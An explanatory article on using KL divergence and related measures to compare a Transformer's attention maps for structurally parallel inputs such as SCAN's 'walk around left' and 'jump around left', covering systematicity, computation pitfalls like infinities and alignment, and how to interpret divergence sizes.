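# Comparing a Transformer's attention maps across two inputs with KL divergence

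## What does it mean for a Transformer to treat two expressions alike?

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of words by letting each word's representation draw on the others. An attention map is a table of weights that sets how much each word in an input draws on every other. Researchers can compare the maps for two inputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The comparison is most interesting for structurally parallel expressions, which share a syntactic frame and differ only in the words that fill its slots, such as "walk around left" and "jump around left". If a model's maps for these two commands are nearly identical, the model may have picked up what the commands have in common, but that conclusion depends on how attention works and on what "alike" means.

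### Attention inside an encoder

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer as a translation system with two halves. An encoder turns the input sentence into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses those vectors to produce the output one symbol at a time. The input is a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the small artificial language discussed here, each token is a word. Each token has a learned vector, called its embedding, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

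These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same division in Transformer language models. Each part adds its result to the vector it received, so a token's own content can reach later layers even where attention contributes little.

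The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned weights. Within a head, three matrices turn the vector of token *i* into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The query at one position and the key at another determine how strongly the two match. The value vector is the content that a token supplies if the match is strong. For token *i* the head first computes an attention score against every token *j*,

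$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. Without the division, Vaswani and colleagues suspected, scores would grow so large in long vectors that training would slow down. A function called the softmax then converts the row of scores into weights, and the head uses the weights to mix the value vectors:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

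In "walk around left", suppose the row for "around" has scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the three words (the numbers are invented). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights in a row are always positive, because exponentials are, and they add up to one, because each is divided by the total. The row is a probability distribution only in the sense that its numbers are non-negative and add up to one. The head blends all the tokens in those proportions rather than picking one at random. The columns of the map need not add up to one, since one token may receive a large weight in every row.

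Every head in every layer has its own attention map. In *Inducing Systematicity in Transformers by Attending to Structurally Quantized Embeddings*, Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2024) compared "walk around left" with "jump around left". The model they analysed has three layers with four heads each, so each command yields twelve encoder maps.

Queries and keys determine a head's attention map, and value vectors do not affect it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes where a head moves information from as completely separable from what information it moves. In its equations, the attention map acts across positions, while the value and output matrices act on each token's vector independently. Two inputs can therefore have identical attention maps even when the head moves quite different content for each.

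### Systematicity

Anyone who can understand "The cat is asleep" and "The dog is awake" can also understand "The dog is asleep" and "The cat is awake". Jiang and colleagues use this example to introduce systematicity, the capacity to handle new combinations of known words and structures. They treat matching attention maps as a sign of systematicity.

The idea has a longer history in cognitive science, where Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* used it against connectionism, the view that the mind is fundamentally a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. A traveller can memorise one line of a phrase book without knowing the next, but nobody learns a language that way, since anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. The natural explanation is that the two sentences have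 the same parts in the same kind of arrangement, and that a speaker's grammar covers the arrangement rather than the individual sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the point to thoughts. If being able to think one thought brings with it the ability to think the other, the mental representations must share parts too. Connectionist networks, as they described them, have no such structured representations, so they concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where psychology operates.

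The complaint, which Fodor and Brian McLaughlin sharpened in 1990, is that nothing in a network's architecture guarantees systematicity, so any network that has it does so by accident. Training can produce a network that recognises both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", but it can equally produce one that recognises only the first. Networks are still capable of systematic behaviour, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can build a network that mimics the circuits of a computer.

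Critics replied that symbolic systems have the same problem, since a programmer can also write symbolic rules that accept one sentence and reject the other. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it shifts the question from kinds of architecture to particular trained systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the point to Transformers, arguing that attention combines the parts of an input but does not guarantee that the model can recombine them systematically.

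The dispute continues. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found that a prominent network, which its makers had presented as matching human systematicity, struggled with rules only slightly different from those in its training data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) takes a more favourable view of networks, partly because people's rule-like generalisation is also imperfect, and a model of the human mind should share that imperfection.

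### The SCAN Add Jump task

Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the philosophers' thought experiment into an actual test in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs commands in a small fragment of English with sequences of actions. It has 13 input words, six actions and 20,910 commands, and fixed rules determine the correct sequence for each command.

| Command | Action sequence |
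|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| walk around left | LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK |
| jump around left | LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP |
| walk left after run twice | RUN RUN LTURN WALK |

SCAN's primitives are "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". All four fit the same slots and follow the same rules. For example, when any primitive comes before "around left", the correct output is a left turn followed by that action, repeated four times. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the whole dataset as templates with slots, plus short lists of words to fill them. In this description, structurally parallel expressions are the same template filled with different words.

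In the Add Jump version of the task, the training set contains the one-word command "jump" and every command without "jump". The test set contains every longer command with "jump". A model can learn from many training examples how "around left" modifies "walk", "look" and "run", but at test time it must apply "around left" to "jump", which appeared in training only on its own.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. Their best network on a random split of SCAN got 99.8% of unseen commands right, but the best on Add Jump got only 1.2%. Transformers at first did little better. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) measured 3.4% on Add Jump for a standard Transformer that scored 100% on the random split. These are small models trained from scratch on SCAN alone. Jiang and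 colleagues note that other researchers have found systematic generalisation in large pretrained models.

It is less clear what the failure shows. Chaabouni and colleagues concede that, strictly speaking, nothing in such training data requires a learner to answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) add in *Jump to better conclusions* that the training data contain no evidence that "jump" is a verb. When they added a single longer "jump" command to the training set, the accuracy of one of their networks rose from 12.5% to 58.2%, and with 32 such commands it reached 99.6%.

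Lake and Baroni had already found a sign of the problem when they measured the similarity between their network's internal representations of commands, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) concluded in *Rearranging the Familiar* that Add Jump is arguably more a test of learning a good embedding for a new word than of composition. Their own experiment supports this reading, since a network that had seen "jump" in many kinds of commands, but never in "jump around right", was correct on 98.43% of the commands containing that phrase.

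This affects attention because the model computes queries and keys from the token vectors. If training leaves the vector for "jump" far from the vectors for the other primitives, its attention scores may well differ from theirs, and so may the attention maps.

### Three senses of "alike"

If a model answers both "walk around left" and "jump around left" correctly, its outputs have the same form, because replacing each WALK with JUMP turns the first action sequence into the second. We call this sameness of output, and we can check it without examining the model's internals.

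A different claim is that the model routes information the same way for both expressions. This sameness of routing means that, at every position, each head gives corresponding tokens the same attention weights.

Sameness of mechanism is a stronger requirement than either, because the same components must do the same job for both commands. A head that carries the verb's identity to the position of "around" would do so for both "walk" and "jump", and the feed-forward networks and the decoder would then process that information in the same way. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) stresses that Fodor and Pylyshyn meant systematicity as a property of representations, so correct answers alone would not have satisfied them.

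A model can produce the same output for two commands without using common routes or common machinery. It could, for example, have memorised both commands separately. A less exotic case arises when, after one layer of attention, the vector at "around" already contains information about the verb. A head in the next layer can then obtain that information either from the verb's position or from "around", so two quite different maps would deliver much the same content.

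Conversely, a model may produce the same attention map for both commands and still output a string of WALKs for "jump around left". The map doesn't show what the value vectors contain, so even with identical weights, later layers might be able to use the vector for "walk" but not the one for "jump".

Attention maps directly show only routing. If the KL divergence between every pair of encoder maps were zero, the encoder would mix positions in the same proportions for both commands. This would not show that the answers have the same form, which can be checked by reading them. Nor would it show that the model uses the same circuit (the set of connected components that causes a behaviour) for both commands, which requires experiments on the model's internals.

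### Why "jump" and "walk" must differ somewhere

A Transformer cannot treat "walk around left" and "jump around left" exactly alike and still get both right. The decoder receives information about the command only through the encoder's output vectors, so if those vectors were identical for the two commands, it would give the same answer to both. But the right answers differ in four of their eight actions. A model that gets both right must therefore carry some difference from the input word through to the decoder.

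The two commands initially differ only in the verb's embedding. Let $\delta$ be the embedding of "jump" minus the embedding of "walk". The first layer's maps will match exactly if the matrices that produce queries and keys send $\delta$ to zero, because both verbs then have the same query and key. A slightly weaker condition is enough, since adding one constant to all the scores in a row leaves its softmax weights unchanged. The difference can still reach later layers through the value vectors or the residual connection, which adds each token's own vector to the attention output. From the second layer on, the vectors for "around" and "left" may also differ between the commands, because attention has mixed in information from the verb. For the maps to match there, the queries and keys must be unaffected by those differences too.

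A model that answers correctly with matching maps must thus separate the kind of word a token is, which may influence the routing, from the particular word it is, which the content must preserve. Jiang and colleagues built this separation into one version of their model. It computes queries and keys from a code that all words of a class share, and values from the individual words.

*Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) changed the correct answers throughout SCAN so that "jump" meant WALK, in both training and test, and left the Add Jump split as it was. The model no longer had to treat "jump" and "walk" differently, and a Transformer scored almost perfectly. The paper attributes this to the Transformer's familiarity with the output symbol, which would mean that at least part of Add Jump's difficulty is that the decoder has to produce JUMP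 in unfamiliar contexts. But training on the new labels could also pull the embedding of "jump" towards that of "walk", which would help the encoder, and we can't separate the two effects from accuracy alone.

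## How is the divergence between two attention maps computed?

Each row of an attention map is a probability distribution, so researchers compare two maps by computing the KL divergence between each pair of matching rows and averaging the results. Several choices in this calculation can change the answer, and a single zero in one row where the other row is nonzero can make it infinite.

### From two inputs to one number

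For "walk around left" and "jump around left", the procedure has four steps.

1. Run both commands through the same trained model and record every head's attention map. Dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen quantities to zero, must be off. Otherwise the maps could differ even between two runs on the same command.
2. Align the tokens. The two commands have the same length, so "walk" pairs with "jump", "around" with "around", and "left" with "left".
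3. Compare matching rows of the same head. For example, the row for "around" in one head of layer 1 goes with the row for "around" in that same head on the other command. The columns follow the alignment too, which sets the weight on "walk" against the weight on "jump".
4. Average the divergences over rows, heads and layers.

Let $a_i^{(l,h)}(x)$ be row *i* of the map that head *h* in layer *l* produces for input *x*. With *L* layers, *H* heads per layer and *n* tokens, the result is

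$$\bar{D}(x, x') = \frac{1}{LHn} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(a_i^{(l,h)}(x) \,\|\, a_i^{(l,h)}(x')\right).$$

In the model that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the twelve maps for each command have three rows each, which gives 36 pairs of rows.

Published work varies in the last step. In reporting their measurement, Jiang and colleagues mention averaging over heads and layers, but not which command came first or how they combined the rows. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study of attention in large language models and human readers, gives a formula that sums the rows instead of averaging them. A sum grows with sentence length, and the study's sentences had about ten words, so its values would be about ten times as large as an average over the same rows.

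Gao and colleagues also averaged the heads of each layer into one map before computing any divergence, which can hide differences between the inputs. Suppose one head's row over two tokens changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) between the inputs, while another head's row changes the opposite way. Each head has a divergence of 1.76 nats, but the average of the two heads is (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, so the divergence between the averaged maps is zero. In general, the KL divergence between the averaged maps is at most the average of the heads' separate divergences.

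### The KL divergence between two rows

Let *p* and *q* be two matching rows, with weights $p_j$ and $q_j$ on token *j*. The KL divergence of *p* from *q* is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

For each token, the logarithm measures the ratio between the two weights, and $p_j$ determines how much that token counts. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats, while a base-2 logarithm would give it in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Individual terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it equals zero only when the rows are identical.

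Take the rows (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), with numbers invented for the purpose:

$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.60} + 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.25} + 0.10 \ln\frac{0.10}{0.15} = 0.10791 - 0.04463 - 0.04055 = 0.0227.$$

Swapping the rows gives 0.0241 instead. The swap inverts each ratio and takes the weights on the logarithms from the other row. In statistics, the first distribution is usually the true one and the second an approximation to it, but two commands have no such roles. Putting "walk around left" first because the model saw it in training would be only a convention, so a paper should state the direction it used.

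A larger change, from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.10, 0.20, 0.70), gives a divergence of 1.17 nats, about fifty times the earlier value. The first token, whose weight falls by a factor of seven, contributes 1.36, the middle token contributes nothing, and the last token subtracts 0.19. The divergence is the same in both directions here because the two rows are mirror images of each other.

If a head's three rows have divergences of 0.0227, 1.17 and 0, their average is 0.40, which is not close to any of them. It therefore helps to report the divergence for each row, or at least for each head, alongside the overall average. How large a value has to be before it matters depends on what one compares it with.

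### Why some divergences are infinite

If *q* gives a token zero weight and *p* gives it any weight, the formula divides by zero and the KL divergence is infinite. If only $p_j$ is zero, the token contributes nothing, because $p \ln p$ approaches zero as *p* does. A pair of rows can therefore have an infinite divergence in one direction and a small one in the other. If both weights are zero, the token also contributes nothing, but code that doesn't handle this case will return an error value.

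Softmax weights are never zero in exact arithmetic, so the divergence between two softmax rows is infinite only when rounding or a mask sets a weight to zero, or when a position in one row has no counterpart in the other.

Rounding matters because a computer can't store arbitrarily small numbers. When a token's attention score is far enough below the highest score in its row, its weight is closer to zero than to the smallest positive number the format can hold, so the computer stores zero, which is called underflow. The table gives the gap in scores at which this happens when the top token in a row has nearly all the weight.

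| Number format | Smallest positive number | Score gap beyond which a weight becomes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, half precision | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 17.3 |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | $9.2 \times 10^{-41}$ | 92.9 |
| 32-bit | $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$ | 104.0 |

The two 16-bit formats differ so much because bfloat16 gives up precision to cover nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers. Some hardware also replaces the smallest numbers with zero to save time, which lowers the gaps to 9.7 for half precision and 87.3 for the other two. Slightly smaller gaps are enough if several tokens share the highest score in the row.

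A gap of 17 is not extreme for a head that concentrates on one token, so half precision can easily produce zeros. The resulting infinity may correspond to almost nothing in the model. Suppose that a token's true weight is 0.00000006 for one command and 0.00000002 for the other. Its real contribution to the divergence is less than a ten-millionth of a nat, but half precision stores the smaller weight as zero, and the reported divergence is infinite. The remedy is to compute the logarithm of each weight directly from the scores,

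$$\ln q_j = s_j - \ln \sum_m e^{s_m},$$

before any rounding to zero can occur. A weight too small to store still has an ordinary logarithm, such as −120, so the divergence stays finite.

Masks, by contrast, are designed to produce exact zeros. Many language models prevent a word from attending to later words, and programs that process several inputs together pad the shorter ones with blank tokens that the model must ignore. In both cases the program sets the score to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (Fan and Tan, 2026) describes sparse attention the same way, with each token allowed to attend only to a selected few tokens. A mask causes no problem if it covers corresponding positions in both inputs. But if a program pads a three-word command to match a four-word one, every row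 of the shorter command's map has a zero in the fourth column, where the longer command's map has a real weight.

The same thing happens without padding whenever a token in one input has no counterpart in the other. If a program gives the missing token a weight of zero, the divergence will be infinite in one direction. More precise arithmetic doesn't help in this case, so the positions have to be aligned.

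If one pair of rows has an infinite divergence, the average is infinite too. For a SCAN command with 36 pairs of rows, 35 could have a divergence of 0.001, but one infinite value would still make the average infinite and hide how the other rows compare. Longer inputs and larger models produce more attention weights, and a zero in any one of them can make the average infinite. An encoder with six layers of eight heads produces 4,800 weights for a ten-token sentence. Jiang and colleagues report infinite values for most of the sentence pairs they tested on a standard translation Transformer. Leaving out the infinite rows gives a finite average, but it may also remove the rows that differ most, so anyone who does this should report how many they left out.

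### Alternatives to the KL divergence

One way to avoid infinities is smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small constant ε and rescales the rest of the row, but the divergence then depends on ε. For example, let *p* = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and let *q* = (0.778, 0.222, 0), which is *p* with its last weight set to zero and the others rescaled. The divergence of *p* from *q* is 0.37 nats when ε is 10⁻³, 1.06 when it is 10⁻⁶, and 2.44 when it is 10⁻¹². The attention maps are the same in all three cases, so smoothed values are comparable only between studies that use the same ε.

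Averaging the KL divergences in the two directions gives a symmetrised KL divergence, which removes the need to choose which input comes first. Infinite values become more common, because the average is infinite if the divergence in either direction is.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence solves both problems by comparing each row with the average of the two, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

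Each token's weight in *m* is at least half its weight in *p*, so the ratio of *p* to *m* can't exceed two, and the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. It reaches this maximum when no token has weight in both rows.

Fan and Tan prefer the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this reason when they measure what a model loses by cutting off part of a row. If the tokens cut off had a total weight of α, the KL divergence of the full row from the shortened one is infinite, while in the other direction it is −ln(1 − α). The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

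$$D_{\mathrm{JS}} = \ln 2 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \ln(1-\alpha) - \frac{2-\alpha}{2} \ln(2-\alpha),$$

which depends only on α and not on how the remaining weight is distributed. They checked the formula on about 270,000 rows from GPT-2, an early language model, and it matched the directly computed values to within the precision of 32-bit arithmetic.

Total variation is simpler still. It adds up the absolute differences between the weights and halves the result:

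$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j |p_j - q_j|.$$

The total variation distance between two attention rows is the share of attention that would have to move to turn one row into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. Because it uses differences rather than ratios, a weight that falls from 0.001 to 0.000001 barely affects it.

The crudest measure is whether both rows give their highest weight to the same position. Jiang and colleagues used this agreement as a second measure for their translation sentences. It has the advantage of always being finite, but it can exaggerate small changes and miss large ones. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) counts as a disagreement, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats. If a head goes from concentrating on one token to attending almost evenly, as in a change from (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), the rows still count as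 agreeing, despite a divergence of 0.97 nats.

The table compares the row (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) with three others. Values for the divergences are in nats.

| Measure | (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) | (0.10, 0.20, 0.70) | (0.778, 0.222, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, original row first | 0.0227 | 1.17 | infinite |
| KL, original row second | 0.0241 | 1.17 | 0.105 |
| Symmetrised KL (average) | 0.0234 | 1.17 | infinite |
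| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0058 | 0.253 | 0.036 |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Same top token? | yes | no | yes |

Total variation is the same for the changes in the first and last columns, since each moves a tenth of the attention. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is six times larger for the last column, because one token there loses all its weight.

The names of these measures are not always reliable. Gao and colleagues call theirs the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but the formula they print is

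$$\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, B_i) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(B_i \,\|\, A_i) \right],$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matching rows of the two maps. The average of the two rows appears nowhere in it, so this is a symmetrised KL divergence, summed over rows. It has no upper limit and can be infinite. For small differences it is also about four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as the first column of the table shows. If their calculations follow the printed formula, their figures are not comparable with true Jensen–Shannon values from other papers.

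There is little direct evidence about which measure works best, and the closest comes from training a model rather than analysing one. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to match its attention to that of a copy of itself that could also see the solution to each mathematics problem. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 32.85% when they penalised mismatches with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and 32.36% and 31.73% with the two directions of the KL divergence. These gaps are small, and a measure that works well in training may not be the best one for describing how two maps differ. For that purpose, I expect the handling of zeros to matter more than the choice among measures that stay finite.

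### Inputs that do not line up

The commands "walk left twice" and "walk around left twice" share three words, but "around" appears in only one of them. The usual fix is to delete the row and column for "around" and divide each remaining row by its new total, so that it adds up to one again. Arib and colleagues did this with the columns for the solution, which only one copy of their model had access to. The division scales all the remaining weights in a row by the same factor, so a token that had twice the weight of another still does.

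They also tried moving the deleted weight onto words of the problem that both copies could see, in proportion to the existing attention. Accuracy after training was 31.39%, against 34.02% with deletion and rescaling. Oddly, accuracy was slightly higher, at 32.15%, when they moved the weight onto randomly shuffled words of the problem. This suggests that differences of under a percentage point in these experiments may be noise.

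Rescaling hides how much attention went to the extra material in the longer input. Suppose a token there puts 95% of its attention on that material and divides the rest as 0.035, 0.010 and 0.005. After rescaling, its row is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). If its row in the shorter input is the same, the divergence is zero, even though almost all of the token's attention in the longer input is on the extra material. A careful comparison would therefore also report the share of attention that was deleted.

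Gao and colleagues used rescaling to compare a model's attention within a sentence before and after they put an instruction, such as a request to paraphrase, in front of it. The divergence fell in the deeper layers of LLaMA, a language model without special training in following instructions, but not in those of Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions with such training. A prefix also pushes every word to a later position, which could change the attention by itself, so they repeated the test with a prefix of five random words. The difference in the deeper layers did not appear. The comparison covers how each word divides its attention within the sentence but leaves out how much attention goes to the instruction.

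Many models split rare words into several tokens, and one input may contain a split word where the other has a whole one. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a Transformer encoder trained on large amounts of English text, which split about 8% of the words in their data. They added up the attention that a split word's pieces receive and averaged the attention that the pieces give. If another word gives weights of 0.30 and 0.25 to the two halves of a split word, the whole word receives 0.55. Every row still adds up to one. Gao and colleagues adopted the same rule. Merging isn't necessary when both inputs split a word in the same way. Adding up the columns can only lower a row's KL divergence or leave it unchanged, because it hides any differences in how the two maps divide attention among the pieces.

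Special tokens, such as the markers that programs add at the start or end of a text, raise a different problem. They align easily, but they can absorb most of the attention. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. An attention sink is a token that receives much attention regardless of the input, and it can make two maps look more alike than they are on the words themselves. Suppose that a head gives 0.90 to the separator for both inputs and divides the remainder as (0.07, 0.02, 0.01) for one and (0.01, 0.02, 0.07) for the other. The KL divergence is 0.117. Removing the separator and rescaling gives the mirror-image rows from the earlier example, whose divergence is 1.17, ten times as large.

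The divergence with the separator included, which is the smaller number, is the right one for comparing the overall distribution of attention, and the divergence without it is the right one for comparing how the head distributes attention among the words. Clark and colleagues found that, starting in layer 5, small changes in attention to the separator had very little effect on BERT's output, and they suggest that heads attend to it when their usual function doesn't apply. This is a reason to care less about the separator, but if a head attends to the words for one input and to the separator for the other, deleting the separator would hide an important difference. It seems safest to compute the divergence both ways.

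### Comparing inputs, heads, models and people

The comparison of "walk around left" with "jump around left" keeps the model and the head fixed and changes the input. Kubota, Tokuoka and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses*, made a similar comparison using a recurrent network with an attention mechanism, whose task was to integrate a given function. They chose two problems whose answers, $\cos^3 x / x$ and $\cos^4 x / x$, differ only in the exponent, and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence separately for each symbol of the answer. In one version of the network, the divergence was much larger for the exponent than for any other symbol. Kubota and colleagues take this as a sign that the network applied a general formula and attended to the exponent where it mattered. One pair of problems is weak evidence for that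 conclusion, but the example shows why it is useful to keep the rows separate, since an average would not have shown where the difference was.

Other studies keep the input fixed and compare heads. Clark and colleagues computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between every pair of BERT's 144 heads on the same text and found that heads in the same layer tend to have similar maps. Their formula sums the divergences over all tokens, whereas their published code, *attention analysis*, averages them. Because every pair of heads processes the same tokens, this choice doesn't affect which heads are closest, and there is no need to align words. A small divergence here means that two heads have similar maps on one text, but it doesn't show whether either head's map would stay similar on a parallel text.

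Comparing different models requires deciding which heads to pair, because head 3 in one model does not correspond to head 3 in another. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) pairs each head with the most similar head in a layer of the other model, using Jensen–Shannon divergence as one of three similarity measures. The paper reports that further training on a specific task changes attention more in a model's higher layers than in its lower ones. Choosing the best match biases the comparison towards similarity, because each additional head in a layer is another chance of a close match. Comparing one model's attention maps across two inputs avoids this bias, since each head is compared with itself.

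Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) compared a model's attention with human judgments in *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?* They asked professional translators to choose the correct French pronoun for an English "it" or "they" and to highlight the words that helped them decide. They turned the highlights into a distribution, with equal weight on each highlighted word and a tiny constant on every other word, and computed its KL divergence from the model's attention. The constant has almost no effect because the human distribution comes first in the divergence, where zeros are harmless.

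The best encoder head had a KL divergence of 3.2, not much better than the 3.6 for attention spread evenly over all words. On a simpler measure, the total weight on the words the translator highlighted, the best encoder head scored 0.61, against 0.04 for even attention. The two scores may come from different heads. The measures also differ, because a head that puts most of its attention on one highlighted word can score well on total weight but have a high KL divergence if it nearly ignores another.

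## How small must a divergence be to count as small?

Jiang and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.001 nats between the attention maps for "walk around left" and "jump around left" in a Transformer trained on an enlarged version of SCAN. For 48 pairs of structurally parallel English sentences, in a modified Transformer trained to translate, they report 0.096. KL divergence has no upper limit, so to judge whether either number is small, a reader needs to know how much the attention changed and what divergence the same model produces on inputs that have no structure in common.

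### From nats to attention scores

Any difference between two rows of attention weights corresponds to a difference in the attention scores behind them. Suppose that the first input gives token *j* the score $s_j$ and the second gives it $s_j + \delta_j$. Let *P* and *Q* be the resulting rows of weights. The softmax multiplies each weight by $e^{\delta_j}$ and rescales the row so that it adds up to one:

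$$Q_j = \frac{P_j e^{\delta_j}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\delta}]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ stands for the average over tokens, weighted by *P*. The logarithm of $P_j / Q_j$ is then $\ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\delta}] - \delta_j$. Averaging this over the tokens gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\delta}] - \mathbb{E}_P[\delta].$$

Adding the same constant to every shift raises both terms equally, so only differences between the tokens' shifts count. When those differences are small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm to second order leaves

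$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \mathrm{Var}_P(\delta).$$

The change from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15) corresponds to shifts of −0.15, 0.22 and 0.41. Half their weighted variance is 0.0213, close to the exact divergence of 0.0227. The approximation is poor for large changes. For the change from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.10, 0.20, 0.70), it gives 0.83, compared with an exact divergence of 1.17.

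By the same formula, a divergence of *D* nats means that the scores typically shifted by about $\sqrt{2D}$ relative to their average. A divergence of 0.001 nats corresponds to a shift of 0.045, which changes a weight by about 5% of its size. A divergence of 0.096 nats corresponds to a shift of 0.44, which is enough to increase a weight by half or reduce it by a third.

Because the divergence weights each token by *P*, a token that receives little attention can change a lot while adding almost nothing to the total. Lowering the score of a token with a weight of 0.001 by 2 removes 86% of its weight, but the divergence is only 0.0011. Most tokens in a long text receive this little attention. Fan and Tan found that in GPT-2 rows of 1,024 tokens, the 32 most attended tokens held 80% of the attention on average.

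### How much attention moves

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a divergence into a limit on the total variation distance, the share of attention that moves:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}.$$

The limit on the share of attention that moved is 0.022 for a divergence of 0.001, and 0.22 for 0.096. It also applies to averages, because the average of several square roots is never more than the square root of the average. An average divergence of 0.096 therefore means that the share of attention that moved, averaged over rows, is at most 22%, though it may be much higher in some rows.

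Some rows are very close to the limit. The last column of the table shows how a row that starts with its attention split evenly between two tokens would change at each divergence.

| KL divergence (nats) | Typical shift in scores | Most attention that can move | Even split becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.022 | (0.522, 0.478) |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.071 | (0.570, 0.430) |
| 0.096 | 0.44 | 0.22 | (0.709, 0.291) |
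| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | (0.898, 0.102) |

On this scale, 0.001 is clearly small. At 0.096, a head that attended equally to two words on one input could favour one of them by more than two to one on the other input. Above 2 nats, Pinsker's bound exceeds one and is uninformative, because a row has only one unit of attention to move.

The same inequality limits how far a head's output, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, can change. If the value vectors stay fixed, attention that moves from one token to another swaps one value vector for another, so the output cannot change by more than the share that moves times the largest distance between two value vectors:

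$$\|o' - o\| \le D_{\mathrm{TV}} \cdot \max_{j,k} \|v_j - v_k\| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}} \cdot \max_{j,k} \|v_j - v_k\|.$$

For 0.001 the output changes by at most about 2% of that distance, and for 0.096 by at most 22%.

In a real comparison the value vectors do not stay fixed, because "jump" and "walk" supply different content. The full change in the output has two parts:

$$o' - o = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\, v_j + \sum_j a'_j\, (v'_j - v_j).$$

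The divergence limits only the first sum, which is the effect of rerouting. The second sum can be large even when the two maps are identical. Neither inequality limits the change in the model's final answer, because later layers can amplify a small difference in one head's output.

### What an average can hide

The translation model has six encoder layers with eight heads each. An average of 0.096 over 48 heads adds up to 4.6 nats, all of which could come from one head while the other 47 have identical maps for both sentences. A head diverges by 4.6 nats when, for example, it gives nearly all its attention to one token in the first sentence and only 1% to the corresponding token in the second. The average also runs over 48 pairs of sentences, so one pair could account for all of it. But if a single pair averages 0.096, at most four of its heads can exceed 1 nat.

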